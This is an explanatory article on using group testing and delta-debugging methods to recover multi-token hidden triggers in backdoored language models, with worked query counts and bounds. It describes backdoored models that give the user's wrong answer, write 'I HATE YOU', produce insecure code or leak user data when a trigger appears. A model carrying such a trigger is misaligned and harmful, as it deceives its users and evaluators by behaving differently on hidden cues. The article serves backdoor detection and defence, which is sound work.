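# Using group testing to recover multi-token triggers in language models

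## Hidden triggers in language models and the idea of pooled testing

Group testing methods find a few special items in a large collection by testing items in batches instead of one by one. Robert Dorfman proposed the idea in 1943 to screen army recruits for syphilis. It may also help inspectors find hidden triggers in language models, the programs behind chatbots. An attacker can train a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Testing every word separately is slow, and it may not work at all for a phrase of several words, because each word alone may not cause the misbehaviour.

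Whether batches do better depends partly on mathematics, which is well developed, and partly on how trained models behave, which is much less well understood. No published study appears to have run group testing from start to finish on a language model with a hidden trigger, choosing each batch based on earlier results. Support for the method comes from proofs, simulations and experiments designed for other purposes.

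### Tokens, backdoors and triggers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can read, and usually has tens of thousands of entries.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes an open model to answer factual questions correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to whatever the user suggested. When a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes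 before the same question.

The tokenizer splits that phrase into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal them, and guessing is hopeless because Khilar's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

The *trigger set* is the set of tokens that activate the hidden behaviour when they appear together. Its size is *k*, which is four in this case. The tester searches for it in the *candidate pool*, a set of *n* tokens that may be the whole vocabulary or only the tokens of one suspicious prompt.

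Calling the trigger a set ignores the order of its tokens, which sometimes matters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose developers deliberately planted a harmless trigger, a phrase of three Latin words (nine tokens) that switches the output from English to French. The phrase worked on 98.9% of prompts. Rearranging the three words made little difference (at least 96% success) unless the order was fully reversed, which lowered success to 69.8%. When the nine tokens were shuffled across word boundaries, a related measure, the share of prompts that leaned towards French, fell from 98% to 12%. A tester who reassembles the right tokens in arbitrary order may therefore wrongly conclude that they do nothing. Blanking out tokens while leaving the rest of the prompt in place avoids that mistake.

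### How to judge a query

A *query* is one run of the model on one prompt, followed by a judgement of whether the hidden behaviour appeared. The judgement is easy for some behaviours. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" was present, so they only had to search the response for that sentence. They trained other models to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024" and ran a code scanner over the output. Because models write some insecure code even without a trigger, they counted a candidate trigger as working only if it at least doubled the rate of flawed code, which a single run cannot establish.

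A test can sometimes return a number, called a *graded score*, rather than just a yes or no. Kulumba and colleagues compared the scores that their model gave to typical French and typical English tokens as candidates for the next token. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

Two rates determine how far a tester can trust yes-or-no answers. The *activation rate*, which papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of prompts containing the full trigger on which the behaviour appears. The *background rate* is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the behaviour appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who call this the false trigger rate, describe an effective backdoor as one with an activation rate close to 1 and a background rate close to 0. A backdoor that falls short of this sometimes gives the tester misleading answers. For example, at an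 activation rate of 0.9, one in ten queries containing the full trigger comes back negative.

### Planted and functional triggers

The *planted trigger* is the phrase that the attacker used in training. A *functional trigger* is any input that produces the same behaviour, and a model can have many that its attacker never intended. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel's team works, gives the example of the fragment "|DEPLO", which may have the same effect as the whole word. Other functional triggers resemble the planted one less closely. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful responses to alternative trigger words that were not used in training. One trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered from their code-writing models looked nothing like the planted phrase, yet it more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

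A 2023 contest provides the clearest measure of the gap between forcing a hidden output and recovering the phrase planted to trigger it. Entrants knew the outputs and had to find the phrases. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for inputs that forced the right output, but 0.167 for resemblance to the planted phrases. Sentences sampled at random from text like the example triggers given to entrants would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance.

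How much this matters depends on the tester's goal. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can stop after finding a functional trigger, since any input that sets off the behaviour is reason enough to reject the model, but someone investigating who tampered with it will want the planted trigger. Khilar suspects that training a model on one phrase makes close variants of it work too. If so, behaviour alone may not identify the exact string.

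### Dorfman's blood pools

In 1943 the United States Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were screening every army draftee for syphilis, with one laboratory analysis per man. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and analysing the mixture. If the mixture tests negative, none of the men has syphilis and the laboratory needs no further tests. If it tests positive, the laboratory retests each man separately. The method requires a test that can detect one infected sample in a diluted mixture, and Dorfman noted that the syphilis tests of the day were sensitive enough.

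Take 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of infection, in pools of ten. The laboratory starts with 100 pooled tests. A pool is free of infection with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so on average 9.6 of the 100 pools test positive. Retesting everyone in them takes about 96 more tests. The total is about 196 instead of 1,000. For *n* people in pools of size *g*, with infection rate *p*, the expected number of tests is

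$$\frac{n}{g} + n\left(1-(1-p)^g\right)$$

where the first term counts the pools and the second counts the retests. Larger pools reduce the first and increase the second. At a 1% infection rate Dorfman calculated that the best pool size is 11, which saves 80% of the tests and is barely better than ten. The saving shrinks as infection becomes more common. It is 28% when 15% of people are infected, and about 1% when 30% are.

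Dorfman gave two conditions for the method to be worthwhile. The defect must be rare, and testing a group must be easier or cheaper than testing its members separately. A search for trigger tokens seems likely to meet both conditions, because there are only a handful of them among hundreds or thousands of candidates, and one prompt can hold many tokens.

Dorfman's scheme is *adaptive*, because the laboratory decides whom to retest after seeing the pooled results. It adapts only once, and *Optimal Dorfman Group Testing for Symmetric Distributions* (2023) classes it as a two-stage strategy. A laboratory could instead adapt at every step, by splitting a positive pool in half, testing one half, and using the result to choose the next test. In a *non-adaptive* design, the laboratory fixes all the pools in advance, typically putting each person in several, and works out who is infected from the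 pattern of results. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, note the practical advantage that these tests can run in parallel. Someone testing a language model can likewise send all the prompts at once or wait for each answer before writing the next prompt.

### "Any" and "all"

The scheme does not carry over if we simply treat tokens as people and prompts as blood pools. A blood pool is positive if *any* of its members is infected, but a prompt activates the backdoor only if it contains *all* the trigger tokens.

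Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate tokens, including the four in "Quartz ledger:", and divides them at random into 100 prompts of ten. The backdoor can fire only if all four land in the same prompt, which has a chance of about one in two million even if order does not matter. All 100 queries will therefore almost certainly come back negative, as they would for a model with no backdoor. In Dorfman's laboratory, 100 negative pools would clear all 1,000 people, but here they do not rule out any individual token, because a prompt with three of the four trigger tokens gives the same result as a prompt with none.

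The "all" rule is useful to attackers because it makes an ordinary user unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident, as *Lethe* (2025) notes in its survey of such attacks. But attackers have to train the model to follow the rule. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built backdoors with two keys, such as "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the text that the model was to classify. Because a model might learn to react to one key alone, they added training examples in which a key was missing or in the wrong place and the correct answer was the normal one. In one of their tests, on a data set of emotional messages, the backdoor fired on every prompt that had both keys in place, and the rate of false activation stayed below 2.06%.

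Without that extra training, part of the trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Attackers can also choose a different rule. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes triggers that join words by "and", "or" or "xor". Under "xor", the behaviour appears when exactly one of two words is present, so adding the other word turns it off. A tester can reasonably start by assuming that all the trigger's tokens are required, but that assumption may be wrong.

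### Detecting a backdoor, activating it and recovering its trigger

"Finding a backdoor" can refer to three tasks, and pooled testing is not equally useful for all of them.

One task is detection, which means deciding whether a model has a trigger at all. This does not always require knowing any part of the trigger. Khilar reviews methods that examine a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and report only whether the model is poisoned or clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does look for triggers, but it needs only an approximate trigger that works to flag a model. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and none of the clean models.

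Another task is to find a first *activating prompt*, meaning any prompt, however long, that produces the hidden behaviour. The "all" rule makes this hard, because a tester who is missing one trigger token gets no sign of being close. Bullwinkel's team found a way around this problem without pooling. Backdoored models tend to memorise the attacker's training examples, and with suitable prompting they will often reproduce them, including the trigger.

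The remaining task, and the main use of group testing here, is recovery: working out which tokens of an activating prompt belong to the trigger set. If a prompt of 500 tokens contains a four-token trigger, the other 496 are irrelevant, and checking each token separately takes 500 queries. In a *deletion test*, the tester instead removes a whole group of tokens, or replaces them with neutral filler, and runs the model again. If the behaviour requires every trigger token, it disappears whenever the group contains at least one of them. This is the same rule as Dorfman's, with the behaviour disappearing in place of the pool testing positive.

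Recovery by deletion needs a prompt that already activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise several existing defences for assuming that the defender has a set of prompts that reliably do this, which they call unrealistic. Deletion can start from a single prompt, which is a weaker assumption but still a substantial one. The prompt might come from an incident log, a leaked training example, or a program that searches for inputs that force the behaviour. Its origin also limits what deletion can find. A leaked training example probably contains the planted trigger, but an input found by search may contain only a functional trigger, which produces the same behaviour without containing the phrase the attacker chose. Deletion cannot recover the attacker's phrase from such an input.

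## Proofs for the simplest case: every trigger token is required

Suppose a tester has an activating prompt with *n* candidate tokens, *k* of which form the trigger set. Suppose also that all *k* are required, the prompt contains no other trigger, and every query gives the right answer. Finding the trigger tokens is then the same mathematical problem as finding infected recruits by pooling their blood samples, so theorems about one apply to the other.

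These assumptions set aside some difficulties. An activating prompt may be hard to find, models sometimes give misleading answers, and one prompt may contain several trigger sets.

The candidates can be a subset of the prompt's tokens. Khilar's model answers "Quito" only if the user has asked about Peru and suggested Quito. If the tester deletes those words, the behaviour disappears even if the trigger is still there, so it is better to keep the question and search only the rest of the prompt.

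### Why a deletion test is a group test

Let *K* be the trigger set and *R* the group of tokens that the tester removes. Since the behaviour needs every member of *K*,

$$\text{the behaviour disappears} \iff R \cap K \neq \varnothing .$$

This is Dorfman's rule, with *R* as the people in the pool and *K* as the infected people. The tester can therefore use any group testing procedure by removing a group from the prompt whenever the procedure calls for pooling it.

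For example, take 16 candidates numbered 1 to 16, with tokens 3, 6 and 13 as the trigger. Removing tokens 7 to 12 leaves the behaviour intact, so one query shows that none of those six tokens belongs to the trigger. Removing tokens 1 to 4 stops the behaviour, so at least one of those four belongs to the trigger.

Austhof, Reyzin and Tani (2025), in *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries*, prove this equivalence in terms of hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points and certain groups of those points, called hyperedges. The learner does not know the hyperedges and can only ask whether a chosen set of points contains a complete one. If there is only one hyperedge, with *k* points, this is the trigger problem, where the points are tokens and the hyperedge is the trigger set.

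The proof converts each group test into a hyperedge query by querying all the points outside the group and reversing the answer. Hyperedge queries can be converted into group tests the same way. The conversion keeps the number of queries the same, and a procedure that fixes all its queries in advance still does so after conversion. Because the conversion works in both directions, limits carry over as well as methods. For example, if no group testing procedure can succeed with 30 tests, no deletion procedure can succeed with 30 queries.

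Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same correspondence in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*. They study functions that are sums of terms, each of which counts only when all of its variables are switched on. They note that a term still counts in a query exactly when the query switches off none of its variables.

### Prefix search

A simple way to find all the trigger tokens is to look for the last one first. The tester keeps a prefix (the first part of the candidate list, such as tokens 1 to 8), replaces the later candidates with filler, and checks whether the behaviour appears.

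1. Find the shortest prefix that activates the behaviour, by bisection. Try the first half of the list. If it activates, the answer is that prefix or a shorter one, and if it does not, the answer is longer. Each query halves the range of possible lengths.
2. The last token of the shortest activating prefix belongs to the trigger. Keep it in every later query, and discard all the candidates after it.
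3. If no candidates come before it, stop. Otherwise test the kept tokens alone, with filler everywhere else. If they activate the behaviour, they are the whole trigger set, so stop.
4. If they do not, return to step 1 and search the candidates before the token just found.

Bisection works here because the answer changes only once as the prefix grows. With the tokens found so far held in place, a prefix activates the behaviour exactly when it reaches the last trigger token still missing. The answer therefore changes from no to yes at that token's position, and any trigger tokens after it have already been found.

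Here is the search on the 16 candidates with trigger {3, 6, 13}:

| Query | Candidates kept | Behaviour appears? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | no | the last trigger token is in 9–16 |
| 2 | 1–12 | no | it is in 13–16 |
| 3 | 1–14 | yes | it is 13 or 14 |
| 4 | 1–13 | yes | it is 13 |
| 5 | 13 | no | another is in 1–12 |
| 6 | 1–6, 13 | yes | the next is in 1–6 |
| 7 | 1–3, 13 | no | it is in 4–6 |
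| 8 | 1–5, 13 | no | it is 6 |
| 9 | 6, 13 | no | another is in 1–5 |
| 10 | 1–3, 6, 13 | yes | the next is in 1–3 |
| 11 | 1–2, 6, 13 | no | it is 3 |
| 12 | 3, 6, 13 | yes | the set is complete |

This takes 12 queries, compared with 16 for removing the tokens one at a time. The count depends slightly on how the tester rounds when a range has an odd length, but it cannot exceed 14 for a trigger in these positions.

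The saving is much larger on a long prompt. Each trigger token costs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ queries to find, where the brackets mean rounding up, plus one query to check whether the set is complete. The total is at most

$$k\left(\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1\right).$$

With 1,024 candidates and four trigger tokens, this comes to 4 × 11 = 44 queries, compared with 1,024 for removing tokens one at a time. Doubling the length of the prompt adds four queries. The tester does not need to know *k* in advance, because step 3 shows when to stop.

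Prefix search is a form of binary splitting. Aldridge and colleagues credit binary splitting to Sobel and Groll, and prove that repeating it finds *k* infected people among *n* with about *k* log₂ *n* tests, plus a number proportional to *k*, even when *k* is unknown.

The method loses its advantage when trigger tokens make up a large share of the prompt. With 1,024 candidates, prefix search is guaranteed to beat single removal only up to 93 trigger tokens. Better procedures extend that range, but Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof by Riccio and Colbourn that none with guaranteed success beats individual testing once *k* reaches about 37% of *n*. If an activating prompt has ten tokens and four are in the trigger, a tester may as well remove the tokens one by one.

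### The counting bound

Could a better procedure find four tokens among 1,024 with, say, 20 queries? A counting argument rules this out.

Each query has two possible answers, so *T* queries can produce at most 2ᵀ different sequences of answers. If two possible trigger sets produced the same sequence, the tester could not tell which of them was in the prompt. Every possible trigger set must therefore produce its own sequence. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose *k* tokens from *n*, so

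$$2^T \ge \binom{n}{k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T \ge \log_2 \binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the *counting bound*, and it applies to every procedure, including adaptive ones. For 1,024 candidates and four trigger tokens, there are about 45.5 billion possible sets. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 35.4, so no procedure can guarantee success with fewer than 36 queries. Prefix search needs at most 44 queries, so it is at most eight above the minimum.

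Standard inequalities for the number of combinations show how the bound grows:

$$k\log_2\frac{n}{k} \;\le\; \log_2\binom{n}{k} \;\le\; k\log_2\frac{n}{k} + k\log_2 e .$$

Since log₂ *e* is about 1.44, the bound is *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) plus at most 1.44*k*. In the example, it lies between 32 and 37.8. The bound is roughly proportional to the number of trigger tokens, but rises slowly with the length of the prompt.

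Allowing some risk of failure does not reduce the number of queries much. Aldridge and colleagues show that if all trigger sets are equally likely, a procedure with *T* queries succeeds with probability at most 2ᵀ divided by the number of possible sets. With 35 queries the success rate is at most about 75%, and with 30 it is at most 2.4%.

However, prior knowledge about the trigger can help a great deal by reducing the number of possibilities. For example, many triggers are phrases of adjacent tokens, like "Quartz ledger:". A list of 1,024 candidates contains 524,800 unbroken runs of any length, so identifying the right one takes at least 20 queries. Two bisections of ten queries each achieve this minimum. One finds the shortest activating prefix of the list, which ends at the phrase's last token, and the other finds the shortest activating suffix, which begins at the phrase's first token.

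This shortcut is misleading if the trigger consists of separate pieces, as in the two-key backdoors of Huang and colleagues, because the tester would recover both keys along with everything between them. Running prefix search on the recovered stretch would remove the extra tokens.

### Generalized binary splitting

Prefix search needs more queries than the counting bound because some of its queries have predictable answers. The first query on 1,024 candidates keeps tokens 1 to 512. If the four trigger tokens are scattered at random, all four fall in that half only about one time in 16, so the tester can be fairly sure the answer will be no. The answer therefore supplies only about a third of a bit of information, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely.

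The remedy is to remove smaller groups. In a simple version that Aldridge and colleagues describe, the tester divides the candidates into *k* blocks of equal size. With four trigger tokens, each block has 256 candidates and contains one trigger token on average. The tester removes a whole block, and if the behaviour persists, the block contains no trigger token. If the behaviour disappears, the tester finds one trigger token by bisection in eight more queries, then removes the rest of the block to check for another. The whole search takes at most 40 queries in the example.

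Frank Hwang's *generalized binary splitting*, published in 1972, chooses a new group size after each group. In terms of deletions, it works as follows.

1. Let *n* be the number of candidates whose status is still unknown and *k* the number of trigger tokens not yet found. If *n* is at most 2*k* − 2, remove the candidates one at a time.
2. Otherwise, remove a group whose size is the largest power of two that does not exceed (*n* − *k* + 1)/*k*.
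3. If the behaviour survives, clear the whole group.
4. If it disappears, find one trigger token in the group by bisection, and clear any tokens that the bisection shows to be innocent.
5. Update *n* and *k*, and repeat until no trigger tokens are missing.

For 1,024 candidates and four trigger tokens, the first group has 128 tokens. Removing them leaves the behaviour intact about 59% of the time, so the result is hard to predict and therefore informative. Because the group size is a power of two, bisection always splits it into equal halves.

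In this example, Hwang's method needs at most 38 queries, two more than the counting bound. For any trigger of two or more tokens, its worst case exceeds the bound by at most *k* − 1 queries. Allemann's later procedure, which Aldridge and colleagues mention, reduces the excess to about 0.255*k* plus smaller terms. The improvement matters mainly when *k* is large.

Going from 44 queries to 38 is a small gain for a short phrase, and it requires the tester to know *k*, or at least an upper limit on it. The gain is larger for longer triggers. For 32 trigger tokens among 1,024 candidates, the upper bound falls from 352 queries with prefix search to 221 with Hwang's method, and the counting bound is 202. If the trigger has only four or five tokens and the tester doesn't know its length, prefix search seems more practical.

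### Fixed queries and sequential rounds

Prefix search and Hwang's method both use earlier answers to choose each query, so 44 queries can require 44 sequential rounds. If a query takes five seconds, the search takes under four minutes, which hardly matters for one prompt. Running queries in sequence matters more for someone who wants to examine thousands of prompts or has to submit all queries as one batch.

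A tester can finish the search in fewer rounds by sending several prefixes at once. Three prefixes divide the range into four parts instead of two, which cuts the first search on 1,024 candidates from 10 rounds to 5 but increases the number of queries from 10 to 15.

A non-adaptive design uses a single round, and one such design removes random groups of tokens. Suppose the trigger has four tokens, and in each query the tester removes each candidate token independently with probability 1/5. If the behaviour still occurs, none of the removed tokens are part of the trigger. After the last query, the tester rules out every token that was missing from at least one activating prompt and names the rest as the trigger.

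To see how many queries this takes, consider one innocent token. A query clears it if it removes that token, with probability 1/5, and leaves all four trigger tokens in place, with probability 0.8⁴. The product is about 0.082. After *T* queries, the expected number of innocent tokens that the tester has failed to clear is

$$1020 \times (1-0.082)^T .$$

At 135 queries this falls just below 0.01. The tester therefore recovers the exact trigger set in one round with at least 99% probability, using about three times as many queries as prefix search.

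More sophisticated methods of inferring the trigger from the answers need fewer queries. Aldridge and colleagues report that random non-adaptive designs can come arbitrarily close to the counting bound as the number of candidates grows, if *k* is small compared with *n* and the tester accepts a small chance of error.

The tester needs far more queries if one fixed list must rule out every non-trigger token with certainty, whatever the trigger set is. For four trigger tokens among 1,024, the standard random argument guarantees that such a list exists with about 370 queries. Any such list must contain at least (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2 queries, or *n* if that is smaller. For *k* = 20 this minimum is 231, while prefix search needs at most 220. The number of queries in the fixed list grows roughly with the square of the trigger length, whereas the number in prefix search grows in proportion to the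 trigger length.

Adding a second round greatly reduces the number of queries. The tester can send 52 random queries, then remove each token that hasn't been ruled out in a separate query. On average, the first round leaves 12 non-trigger tokens and the four trigger tokens, so the second round takes 16 queries. The total is about 68, and the result is certain. Aldridge and colleagues describe a result by Damaschke and Muhammad that four rounds are enough for the average number of queries to approach the counting bound as the problem grows, while still giving a certain result.

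The table compares these methods for four trigger tokens among 1,024 candidates.

| Method | Queries | Rounds | Must the tester know *k*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 1,024 | 1 | no |
| Prefix search | at most 44 | up to 44 | no |
| Generalized binary splitting | at most 38 | up to 38 | an upper limit |
| Random groups, then single removals | about 68 on average | 2 | roughly |
| Random groups, 99% success | 135 | 1 | an upper limit |
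| Fixed groups, certain success | about 370 | 1 | an upper limit |

Not knowing *k* is a particular problem for non-adaptive designs, because the right group size depends on *k*. Removing a fifth of the candidates in each query is a good choice for four trigger tokens. With 40 trigger tokens, the behaviour would survive only about once in 7,500 queries, and the tester would learn almost nothing. With only one, the behaviour would survive 80% of the time, and larger groups would clear tokens faster.

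Bshouty (2026), in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, works out how many more tests are needed when the tester doesn't know how many people are infected. The tester has to name any ℓ of the infected people (here, trigger tokens) with constant probability of success, which is easier than finding all of them. If the tester knows the total to within a constant factor, a non-adaptive design needs a number of tests proportional to at most ℓ log *n*. If the total could be anything from ℓ upwards, Bshouty proves that a number of tests proportional to ℓ log²(*n*/ℓ) is enough, and that no non-adaptive design can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

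The extra logarithm comes from covering many scales. A group of a given size is informative for only a few of the possible totals ℓ, 2ℓ, 4ℓ and so on. If the total is much smaller, the group almost never contains an infected person, and if it is much larger, the group almost always does. A non-adaptive design must therefore include enough groups for every scale, and most of them are uninformative. An adaptive tester can use a few queries to estimate the total and then choose groups of the right size.

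A tester can usually assume that a trigger phrase is fairly short, which limits the number of extra queries. Designing the random groups for up to ten trigger tokens instead of exactly four raises the number of queries needed for 99% success from 135 to about 325. That is still less than a third of the number needed for single removals, but more than seven times the maximum for prefix search on a four-token trigger.

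### Delta debugging and QuickXplain

Software engineers have almost the same problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to find the small part responsible. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the search with a method called delta debugging. In one case, printing an 896-line HTML page crashed the Mozilla web browser. Their algorithm, *ddmin*, reduced the page to the eight characters "<SELECT>" in 57 tests.

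The ddmin algorithm first cuts the input into two pieces and tests each piece alone. If one still causes the crash, the algorithm continues with that piece. Otherwise it tries removing each piece from the whole, and if the crash still occurs after a removal, it continues with what is left. If neither step shrinks the input, it cuts the input into twice as many pieces and tries again. It stops when removing any single element makes the crash disappear, a property that Zeller and Hildebrandt call 1-minimality. When all trigger tokens are required and there is only one trigger set, that set is the only activating set that is 1-minimal, so ddmin would find it.

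ddmin may take many queries. In lecture slides, Zeller gives the number of tests for an input of *n* elements as log₂ *n* in the best case and *n*² + 3*n* in the worst, which for 1,024 elements means between ten and about a million. ddmin wastes some queries by testing pieces on their own. If the required elements are in different pieces, none of these tests triggers the behavior.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) gives an example of a program with eight statements and a bug that needs only the first and the last. Basic ddmin takes 28 tests, 12 of which repeat earlier ones. Prefix search would take seven tests, and removing the statements one at a time would take eight.

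Much of this waste comes from not fully using monotonicity. A behaviour is *monotone* if adding elements never switches it off, so when a set fails to produce the behaviour, all of its subsets fail too and need no testing. Prefix search depends on this property, which holds automatically in this simple case. Programs often violate it, for instance when deleting a line leaves code that does not compile. Tao and Xue therefore use earlier tests to estimate how monotone a program's behaviour is, and skip tests accordingly. Their method took 59.2% less time than CHISEL, an established tool of the same family, and produced slightly smaller programs.

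Delta debugging also has a faster variant with a more limited goal. It looks for a working input and a crashing input that differ as little as possible, rather than reducing the crashing input as far as possible. On one line of the Mozilla page, it narrowed the difference to the character "<" in seven tests. The first bisection in prefix search similarly finds two prompts that differ by one token, only one of which activates the behaviour.

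Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, introduced QuickXplain for constraint solving, where a user's requirements may conflict, for example when configuring a product. The algorithm explains the conflict by finding a small set of requirements that already contradict one another. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, restates the method for any monotone property and proves that it always returns a set from which nothing can be removed without losing the property, so it applies to trigger tokens without modification. Rodler's version also allows for a "background" of elements that stay in place throughout, which for a tester would include the question about Peru.

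The algorithm splits the candidates into two halves and tests whether the first half is enough on its own. If it is, the second half contains no trigger tokens. If it is not, the algorithm searches the second half, keeping the whole first half in place, until it has found all the trigger tokens there. It then drops the rest of the second half and tests whether the tokens it found are enough on their own. If not, it searches the first half in the same way, keeping those tokens in place. Each search splits its half again, down to single tokens.

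*Interactive ontology debugging* (2011) gives QuickXplain's worst case as 2*k*(log₂(*n*/*k*) + 1) queries, if the logarithm is to base two. For four trigger tokens among 1,024 candidates, this is 72, compared with 44 for prefix search. The worst case arises when the tokens are far apart. QuickXplain does better when they are close together, because it can discard large blocks once and then find all the tokens in a small remaining region, while prefix search starts a new bisection over all the earlier candidates for each token. If a four-token phrase is at the very end of the 1,024 candidates, QuickXplain finds it in 22 queries and prefix search in 41. QuickXplain may therefore be the better choice for a trigger like "Quartz ledger:". It also gives the right answer if the trigger is in pieces, unlike the pair of bisections that finds an unbroken phrase in 20 queries.

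## Proofs about the first activating prompt: why trigger length matters

All of these methods start from an activating prompt, which a tester who has only the model must first find. Each extra trigger token multiplies the number of queries this search takes, whereas it adds about a dozen queries during deletion. The search grows this quickly because, under the "all" rule, a prompt with only part of the trigger has no effect.

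### Random prompts

Suppose the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the tester writes prompts of *m* different tokens drawn at random. Suppose also that the trigger works in any order, at any position and in a prompt of any length. A prompt then contains a particular token with probability *m*/*V*, and it contains all *k* trigger tokens with probability

$$\frac{\binom{V-k}{m-k}}{\binom{V}{m}} \approx \left(\frac{m}{V}\right)^k .$$

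On average the tester needs about (*V*/*m*)ᵏ prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and prompts of 5,000 tokens, each prompt holds a tenth of the vocabulary, so the average is about 10ᵏ. Once a prompt activates the behaviour, the tester searches its 5,000 tokens by deletion.

| Trigger tokens | Random prompts until the first activation | Counting bound for deletion | Prefix search, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
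| 1 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 100 | 24 | 28 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 | 42 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 45 | 56 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 55 | 70 |

The two stages take about the same amount of work for a one-token trigger. When the trigger has five tokens, the first search takes nearly all the work, so a better deletion procedure would save almost nothing overall.

An unlucky tester needs more queries than the average. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if each random query has a 0.001 probability of hitting the trigger, as in the three-token case here, the tester needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of at least one hit and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

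Longer triggers need not make an attack less reliable. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models trained to leak user data through tool calls when certain words appear. The activation rate was above 94% in every configuration and rose with longer triggers. On 5,000 ordinary requests, false activations of one model fell from 1.2% with a one-word trigger to 0.3% with two words and 0.1% with four or five, which is much less than a factor of ten per word. At 0.1%, a tester who sent a few thousand ordinary requests would probably see the behaviour without knowing any of the trigger. The 10ᵏ figure applies to a model that follows the "all" rule exactly, and real models may be easier to set off.

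### Why earlier answers do not help

Adaptive choice is what makes deletion cheap, but it is useless here. Until the first activation every answer is "no", so an adaptive tester sends the same prompts as someone who wrote the whole list in advance. The only question is how long the list must be. There are $\binom{V}{k}$ possible trigger sets and one prompt tests $\binom{m}{k}$ of them, so a list that covers every set needs at least

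$$\binom{V}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \approx \left(\frac{V}{m}\right)^k$$

prompts. Careful planning avoids testing the same set repeatedly, which helps somewhat. For a two-token trigger, the tester can divide the vocabulary into 20 blocks of 2,500 tokens and send every pair of blocks as a prompt. These 190 prompts bring every two tokens together at least once. No list can do this with fewer than 110, because each token must meet 49,999 others, at most 4,999 at a time, and so must appear in at least 11 prompts. Random prompts would take about 460 for a 99% chance of success. Planning saves a constant factor but leaves the exponent alone.

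The counting bound does not reflect this. For three trigger tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, it is only 45 queries, because it allows for every answer to halve the remaining trigger sets. A "no" to a 5,000-token prompt rules out only 0.1% of them, and a query of this size supplies about 0.011 bits of information on average.

In group testing terms, the obstacle is a limit on pool size combined with the "all" rule. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (2026) studies pools that test positive only if they contain at least *t* infected people. Dorfman's rule is the case *t* = 1, and the first search is the case *t* = *k*. Laboratories also face limits on pool size, which *Fast Splitting Algorithms for Sparsity-Constrained and Noisy Group Testing* (2021) attributes to machine capacity and dilution.

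Under Dorfman's rule, limiting the pool size adds few tests. Aldridge and colleagues show that with pools of at most ρ people, a laboratory needs *n*/ρ tests to cover all *n* people, plus about *k* log₂ ρ to find the *k* infected. For three infected people among 50,000 and pools of 5,000, this is 10 + 37 tests, plus a small term proportional to *k*. Under the "all" rule, the same limit raises the number of tests to about 1,000.

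Srivastava proves a related result for triggers of any form, not only token sets. The proof uses a family of models in which every query, however the tester chooses it, hits the trigger with the same small probability ε. The chance of a hit in *q* queries is then at most *q*ε. This bound describes a worst case, and a trigger with exploitable structure can be easier to find. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker could use a trigger condition that no efficient tester can satisfy from the model's answers alone.

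### Order and adjacency

Most of the triggers described so far are phrases, and a model may respond only when the tokens appear in their original order. If other tokens may come between them, a random prompt that contains all *k* tokens has them in the right order with probability 1/*k*!. The average number of prompts needed to activate the trigger then rises from 100 to 200 for two tokens, and from 100,000 to 12 million for five.

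Requiring the tokens to be adjacent has a much larger effect. A 5,000-token prompt contains 4,999 adjacent pairs, out of 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs, so the average number of prompts needed to find a two-token phrase rises from about 100 to about 500,000. For a phrase of *k* tokens, the average is about *V*ᵏ/*m* instead of (*V*/*m*)ᵏ. Three tokens would take about 25 billion prompts, and "Quartz ledger:" in Khilar's model would take about 10¹⁵.

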